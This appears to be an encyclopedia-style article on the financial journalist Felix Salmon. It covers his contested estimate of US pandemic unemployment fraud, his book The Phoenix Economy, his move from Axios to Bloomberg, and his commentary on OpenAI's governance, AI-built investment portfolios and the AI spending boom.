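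The article's only such estimate came from Blake Hall, the chief executive of ID.me, which sold identity checks to state unemployment offices. Hall also claimed that as much as half of all the money might have been stolen. The second expert, Haywood Talcove of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, estimated that at least 70% of what impostors stole had left the country. Talcove's company also sells fraud detection, and his figure is a share of the stolen money, so it can't confirm the total. Salmon described ID.me as a service that tries to prevent this kind of fraud, but he didn't explain how Hall reached his estimate. In March, the title of an interview with Hall on the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Fraudian Slip Podcast* had put the possible total at over $200 billion, half the estimate in Salmon's article.

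Other journalists saw the problem the same day. CNN (2021) called the claim "provocative" and noted that ID.me was marketing itself to states. *You won't believe how much pandemic-relief unemployment benefits may have been stolen* (2021), on the conservative site Hot Air, made the same point about both of Salmon's experts but acknowledged that they might be right. According to The National Interest's *Joe Biden, Help*, most other estimates were in the single- or double-digit billions. The left-leaning Discourse Blog called the piece a scandal.

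The number mattered because Congress had added $300 a week to unemployment benefits and Republicans wanted to end the supplement early. Within days the Independent Women's Forum (2021), citing ID.me's interview with Fox Business, almost entirely dropped Hall's qualifier "as much as." It wrote that "a stunning half" of the money had been stolen and that states should therefore cut off the supplement.

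Salmon replied on 17 June with a special edition of Axios Capital. Axios (2021) gives its length as 1,899 words, all on this one subject. The Labor Department's inspector general had used an improper payment rate of 10.6%, and Salmon explained that this was a floor taken from before the pandemic. His main evidence was what happened to claims when states tightened their checks:

| Program | Weekly claims before | Weekly claims after | Fall |
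|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, gig workers' program, new claims | 570,400 | 6,700 | 99% |
| Arizona, gig workers' program, continuing claims | 268,556 | 85,174 | 68% |
| Arizona, regular program, new claims | 75,041 | 2,759 | 96% |
| Florida, all new claims | 111,904 | 10,480 | 91% |
| New York, gig workers' program | 43,863 | 3,421 | 92% |

The job market can't explain falls this large and sudden. They are good evidence of fraud on a huge scale, but poor evidence of how much money was lost. Most of the table counts new claims, and a state loses nothing on a bogus claim it rejects. Arizona's continuing claims are closer to actual payments, but some of the people who disappeared from that row may have been genuine claimants who got stuck. Notes on the Crises' *ID.ME Says There Has Been Massive Unemployment Benefits Fraud* describes a confusing system that could delay urgently needed benefits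 for months. Salmon wrote that fraud surged in a state when criminals worked out how to get past its system. A rate from the worst weeks in the worst-hit states therefore can't be applied to the whole country over more than a year.

He also compared the 29.6 million continuing claims in August 2020 with an official count of 13.7 million unemployed. He acknowledged that some people could qualify for benefits without counting as unemployed. In November 2020, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, had given another reason for the gap. States were working through backlogs, and one person claiming several past weeks could appear in the figures several times.

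Salmon wrote that Axios had approached ID.me and had received no pitch or press release. Hall told him that each video interview cost the company $7, that it made 50 cents on every applicant who didn't need one, and that about 14% did. On those figures, ID.me lost roughly 55 cents per applicant. But a young company can lose money on its contracts and still gain from them, and investors had just valued ID.me at $1.5 billion. Salmon was answering a charge that ID.me had planted the story, but the more serious complaint was that nobody else had checked the $400 billion figure. Under the label "The other side", where Axios readers would expect a dissenting view, he quoted House Republicans who repeated it.

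The original article has an update note about an added White House quotation but no correction. In the follow-up, Salmon still cited the $400 billion figure, attributing it to ID.me, but he defended the looser claim that the total was "enormous".

He was right about that. ProPublica reported the inspector general's estimate of at least $87 billion in fraudulent and improper payments, which the inspector general admitted was probably too low. In September 2023 the GAO estimated fraud in the unemployment programs from April 2020 to May 2023 at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of the benefits paid. Salmon's critics who expected a few tens of billions had underestimated the fraud. But his headline number was three to four times the GAO's, even though the GAO's estimate covered almost two more years of payments.

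The mistake is odd for a writer who had been so skeptical of alarming claims about CDOs in 2007. If another reporter had published Hall's figure in 2010, Salmon would probably have rebutted it on his blog the same day.

### The Phoenix Economy

Salmon's book *The Phoenix Economy: Work, Life, and Money in the New Not Normal* came out in May 2023. The subtitle plays on "the new normal", a phrase that investors used after 2008 for a long stretch of slow growth. Salmon thought the pandemic had instead made the world less predictable. He told *Firing Line* (PBS, 2023) that "we have a brand new world now" and that most people didn't understand how different it was. He expected upsides as well as downsides. Many of the consequences are "surprisingly positive", according to the publisher's description reproduced on Tertulia's *The Phoenix Economy*.

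In *The Phoenix Economy*, Salmon gave a generational explanation for the speculative boom of 2020 and 2021 in cryptocurrencies, digital collectibles and "meme stocks" (shares that small investors bid up together online). He argued that millennials took a chance on getting rich and, in doing so, rejected their elders' ideas about investing. getAbstract's summary of the book singles this out as one of its insights.

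A more mundane explanation is that the big US brokers had stopped charging commissions in October 2019, and a few months later people were stuck at home with government checks. If that was the whole explanation, the appetite for risk should have faded along with the checks, and for a while it seemed to. Bitcoin lost about three-quarters of its value in the year to November 2022, so Salmon was publishing near the bottom. It then passed $100,000 for the first time in December 2024. That only partly supports Salmon's view that something lasting had changed, because by then large institutions were buying through regulated funds, and a rebellion against older generations doesn't explain their buying.

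The book's other large subject is work, including the pandemic's effects on workplaces and people's mental health. In surveys by the economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, working from home still accounted for about a quarter of paid US workdays in 2025, up from roughly 7% before the pandemic. But the bargaining power workers had in 2021 and 2022, when Americans were quitting their jobs at a record rate, has not lasted. By 2025 they were quitting less often than in 2019.

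On *Firing Line* Salmon also argued for abolishing the debt ceiling, the legal limit on federal borrowing, which was then weeks from forcing a default. He said that minting money would be better than defaulting, a reference to an old proposal for the Treasury to strike a platinum coin of enormous face value and deposit it at the Federal Reserve. Congress suspended the ceiling in June, so the coin was never tested in the courts or markets.

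The book won the 2023 award for investing and personal finance books from SABEW, the American association of business journalists. getAbstract, which sells book summaries, rated it 8 and called it perceptive. Its broadest forecast, that life after Covid would be more volatile, is the hardest to assess because almost any later shock could count in its favor, and Salmon did not define the return to normal that would disprove it. His narrower claims about investors and offices are more useful because they are easier to test. On the evidence so far, his predictions about where people work have held up better than his explanation of why investors gamble.

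### From Axios to Bloomberg

Salmon left Axios at the end of May 2025. Roush (2025) reported the news on 16 May in *Axios chief financial correspondent Salmon is departing*, and Salmon discussed it on the 30 May episode of *Slate Money*, which covered why employers pay people to leave. His stories in his final fortnight at Axios were typically varied, covering a tax bill's effects on colleges, a jump in the shares of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac after a post by President Trump, and why there are so many star ratings.

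Bloomberg News then hired him as a senior writer, according to Roush's *Bloomberg hires Salmon as senior writer*. He reportedly started in September 2025.

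## His writing and broadcasting on the economics of AI

Before he joined Bloomberg, Salmon wrote for Axios about who controls OpenAI and how AI might affect the fund industry. On *Slate Money*, he and his co-hosts have discussed the boom in capital spending on AI (chiefly on chips, data centers and power) and the prices investors pay for AI companies.

### Who controls OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By Monday, the company was on its third chief executive in three days, and Microsoft had said it was hiring Altman. By then, Salmon had published *How tensions over profitability at OpenAI turned into a full-blown crisis* on Axios, in which he traced the crisis to the company's structure.

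OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI without having to earn a return. The research cost too much for that, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, which went on to raise $13 billion from Microsoft (Aspan, 2023, *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*). The nonprofit's board kept control. Investors accepted a "capped profit", a limit on their returns, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. Salmon's article refers readers to Axios' *How a Silicon Valley nonprofit became worth billions*, which gives the limit for early investors as 100 times their money.

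That limit is loose, because an investor would have to earn about 58% a year for ten years to reach it. Until then, the investor would want profits as much as any other shareholder.

Salmon pointed out that nonprofits often own businesses, citing Patagonia, Bloomberg and Newman's Own in the United States, and Bertelsmann and Novo Nordisk abroad. In that model the business makes money and the nonprofit spends it on something else, so the two rarely conflict. But OpenAI had no profits to spend, and its nonprofit wanted the subsidiary itself to research and develop safe AI. The nonprofit's goals favored releasing fewer products and making them public goods, while the subsidiary existed to sell products and gave investors such as Microsoft privileged access.

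The contrast is good, but Bloomberg doesn't belong on the list. In 2023, Michael Bloomberg still owned most of the company himself and had only promised to leave it to his foundation.

Salmon then counted four centers of power: the board, the senior managers, the employees and the outside investors. "None of their interests are entirely aligned," he wrote. Nearly all the employees worked for the subsidiary and looked forward to selling some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman, who "weirdly" owned no shares, had been trying to raise billions of dollars from Saudi Arabia and others for a separate AI company. Some employees who thought OpenAI was becoming too commercial had left as early as 2020, and those who remained mostly supported Altman.

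These details suggest a simpler division than the one Salmon drew. Whatever their differences, the employees, the investors and Altman all wanted the for-profit business to carry on, and only the board was prepared to put it at risk. Aspan quotes the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who saw more clearly than Salmon how this would end. Levine wrote that the board had all the governance rights but the investors had the money, and that control of OpenAI would be worth little if everybody left for Microsoft. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to do that. Two days after Salmon's article, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

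Salmon did get the general direction right. He wrote that capitalist imperatives had become so deeply embedded in OpenAI that they were "probably impossible to expunge". Fortune (2025) reported that the company reached a tentative agreement with Microsoft in September 2025 over the nonprofit's future stake. The following month it finished converting the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the directors and received about 26% of the company, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over the long run.

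Whether the nonprofit gained from the change depends on how well OpenAI does, because it gave up much of its claim on an enormous success in return for a fixed share of the whole company. Suppose an early investor's $10 million stake grows to $3 billion. Under the cap, $2 billion of that would have gone to the nonprofit, but now the investor keeps it all. If the stake reaches only $500 million, the nonprofit would have received nothing from it under the cap, so the fixed share is worth more.

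The change also brought OpenAI closer to the model Salmon had contrasted it with. Its nonprofit now holds a large stake in a business and gives money away. By autumn 2025, the nonprofit was taking applications for $50 million in grants for work such as improving public understanding of AI.

Salmon ended by citing OpenAI's charter, which states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and observed that humanity was the one stakeholder with no influence over the outcome. That was true over the weekend of the firing, but his list of four power centers left out state attorneys general, who represent the public in overseeing American charities. In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI restructure only after it accepted conditions on safety and on the nonprofit's control.

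In the article, Salmon also wrote, rather sardonically, that OpenAI's founders had set out to prevent "the existential risk posed by profit-hungry technologists". He didn't give his own estimate of how dangerous AI is or discuss how governments should regulate it.

### AI and the ETF

In May 2025, during his last weeks at Axios, Salmon wrote *How AI could end the ETF boom*. An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a basket of investments whose shares trade like a stock. The United States had almost as many ETFs as listed stocks. Salmon thought AI might stop the number of ETFs from growing, because inventing a strategy would soon be easier than finding a fund that followed it.

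His example was Generated Assets, a tool that the online broker Public had released the week before. A customer types in an idea, such as cannabis companies, and the tool returns a list of stocks and the share of the portfolio to put in each. YOLO, a cannabis ETF, charged 1.03% a year, and VICE, an ETF of "sin stocks", charged 0.99%. YOLO's fee on $10,000 is $103 in the first year, and over ten years fees at that rate reduce the investor's final balance by about a tenth.

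The tool's list was free, but customers at first had to buy the stocks themselves. Public planned to let them import a portfolio later that summer and have it rebalanced periodically for a fee. Jannick Malling, the broker's co-chief executive, suggested to Salmon that this would cost significantly less than the ETFs.

For the article, Salmon tested Generated Assets, which showed how each portfolio would have performed over the previous ten years. He asked it for a portfolio that mirrored the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. The result should have matched the index, but the tool reported a gain of 3,761%, against 248% for the index.

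The tool had calculated returns as if somebody had bought today's portfolio ten years ago. A made-up index of two companies shows how much difference this makes. Ten years ago one was worth $10 billion and the other $990 billion, and now each is worth $1 trillion. If someone put $100 into the index at the start, $1 went into the small company and $99 into the large one, and the total is now $200. But the companies now have equal weights, so the flawed test puts $50 into each at the start. The $50 in the small company grows a hundredfold, and the test shows $100 growing to about $5,050.

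In the real index the small company was the chipmaker Nvidia. The tool gave it a weight of 5.5%, which was correct for 2025, but in 2015 Nvidia made up less than 0.1% of the index. Salmon also noticed that the test omitted companies that had done badly and dropped out of the index. His explanation is correct but may be incomplete. Nvidia's shares rose roughly 250-fold over the decade, so a 5.5% stake would account for about 1,400 of the 3,761 percentage points. Other recent winners, or some further fault in the tool, must account for the rest.

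Malling replied that Public was working on a way to test strategies instead of fixed portfolios. That is the right fix, because a strategy of "hold the 500 largest companies" would have bought very little Nvidia in 2015. Strategies are harder to test for the ideas that make the tool fun. The Daily Upside's *AI-Built Indexes for Anyone*, which credits Salmon with spotting the flaw, reports that a request for companies with remote-work policies produced a portfolio that had gained 594% since 2015. Nobody in 2015 could have known which companies would have those policies in 2025. Hindsight doesn't raise every portfolio's return, though, and a set of cereal companies had returned only 58%, well behind the index.

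Financial advisers told the site they worried about how people would use such tools. Daniel Milks had seen clients jump into algorithm-driven strategies without understanding the risks or the taxes, and said niche portfolios could "look good in a backtest but fall apart in real life". Advisers have an interest in telling people not to pick their own investments, but Salmon's test supports Milks on this point.

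Salmon's forecast is less convincing than his test. He predicted trouble for the thousands of small, expensive funds but excluded the few giant index funds, which hold most of the money in ETFs and charge almost nothing. That seems reasonable, but he ended by saying that when AI makes laborious work free, technologies such as index funds "will start becoming obsolete", a claim that also covers the giant funds.

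He also left out an important tax advantage of ETFs. In the United States, an ETF can usually change its holdings without creating a tax bill for its investors, because it hands shares that have gained value to large trading firms instead of selling them. Someone who rebalances individual stocks in a taxable account has to sell those that have risen and pay tax on the gains, so a custom portfolio can cost more than a fund even if the software is free.

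Salmon saw that software could help with taxes. He imagined telling an AI agent to put any new cash into the stocks with the largest gains, then donate the same dollar amount of those stocks to charity, starting with the shares bought at the lowest price. Suppose an investor paid $1,000 for shares now worth $10,000. The agent buys another $10,000 of the stock and gives away the old shares. The investor owns as much of the company as before and can usually deduct the gift, and nobody pays tax on the $9,000 gain. People can already do this by hand, but few would go to the trouble every time they had money to invest.

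The boom has continued so far. Later in 2025 the number of US ETFs passed the number of listed US companies, and fund companies launched a record number of new ETFs that year, more than a thousand. Cheap custom portfolios have not yet discouraged them from launching funds, but this doesn't refute Salmon's prediction, because he gave no date.

### The AI boom on Slate Money

*Slate Money* is a weaker guide to Salmon's opinions than his articles are, because Slate usually describes what the hosts discussed without saying who argued what, and guests often do the explaining. On 14 March 2026, the technologist and journalist Paul Ford joined Salmon, Elizabeth Spiers and Emily Peck to discuss the state of the AI boom. In that episode, *A.I. Is a Hyperobject*, Ford called AI "a hyperobject that touches everything in unknowable ways". The philosopher Timothy Morton coined "hyperobject" for things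 too spread out in time and space for anyone to see whole, such as global warming. Ford also talked about AI in war and "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and AI writes it. In April, the economist Daron Acemoglu spoke to Peck alone on the podcast and argued that AI should help workers instead of replacing them.

The episode of 4 April dealt with OpenAI's new $122 billion funding round, which valued the company at $852 billion, according to *OpenAI closes funding round at an $852B valuation*, a CNBC headline posted on Hacker News. That is almost ten times the valuation at which its employees had hoped to sell shares in 2023. The hosts discussed what the deal meant for private and public markets. Companies have traditionally gone public when they needed more money than private investors would supply. That same week, SpaceX filed for a stock market listing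 that would raise as much as $75 billion, the most ever, as Levine (2026) noted in *OpenAI Is Almost Public*, but OpenAI had just raised far more without listing.

Once a company lists its shares, it has to face investors who doubt it as well as the few believers who could fund it privately. The Financial Times article *SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs set to test limits of AI boom* warned that all three companies were losing a lot of money and that public investors might be less patient with the losses. At the $1.75 trillion valuation that bankers wanted for SpaceX, buyers would pay 91 times its annual revenue.

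Two weeks later the hosts discussed Allbirds, a sneaker company that had announced a move into AI infrastructure. According to Slate's summary, they explained why this absurd-sounding plan was "a pretty clever piece of financial engineering". A listed company whose shares jump on such news can sell new ones at the higher price, whether or not the business ever works, but the buyers may lose money. Long Island Iced Tea's shares soared after it renamed itself Long Blockchain in 2017, but Nasdaq delisted it the next year.

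Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $110 billion in revenue for the first quarter of 2026, partly because of AI's demand for computing. On 2 May the hosts also discussed reasons to doubt that this pointed to future growth. One reason, which they may or may not have raised, is that one AI company's revenue is often another's capital spending. 12 Grams of Carbon's *OpenAI's Magic Money* quotes a Bloomberg account of such deals in 2025. Nvidia agreed to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI agreed to a $300 billion data-center deal with Oracle, and Oracle was spending billions on Nvidia's chips. Each company can report healthy sales as long as investors keep putting money in.

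In December 2025 Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to license its characters for Sora, OpenAI's video generator. According to the episode list published with Slate Money's *The National Debt Question*, the hosts treated the deal as a precedent and asked how well OpenAI could enforce the limits on the characters' use. By the end of March they were discussing OpenAI's sudden decision to shut Sora down.

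An automated podcast index, on its page *Felix Salmon*, credits him with reporting in May 2026 on JPMorgan chief executive Jamie Dimon's endorsement of the boom in AI capital spending. The optimism in that report is Dimon's, not Salmon's.

Lenders have since become more wary. In *The AI boom is running out of credit*, Blakeley (2026) wrote in November that yields on the safest data-center bonds had risen from below 5% at the start of the year to nearly 7%. A company borrowing $10 billion would pay about $200 million more in interest each year. Bank analysts warned that selling new bonds would become much harder as yields approached 8%. Salmon had described a similar problem in 2007, when he worried that cheap secondhand CDOs would leave nobody willing to buy new ones.
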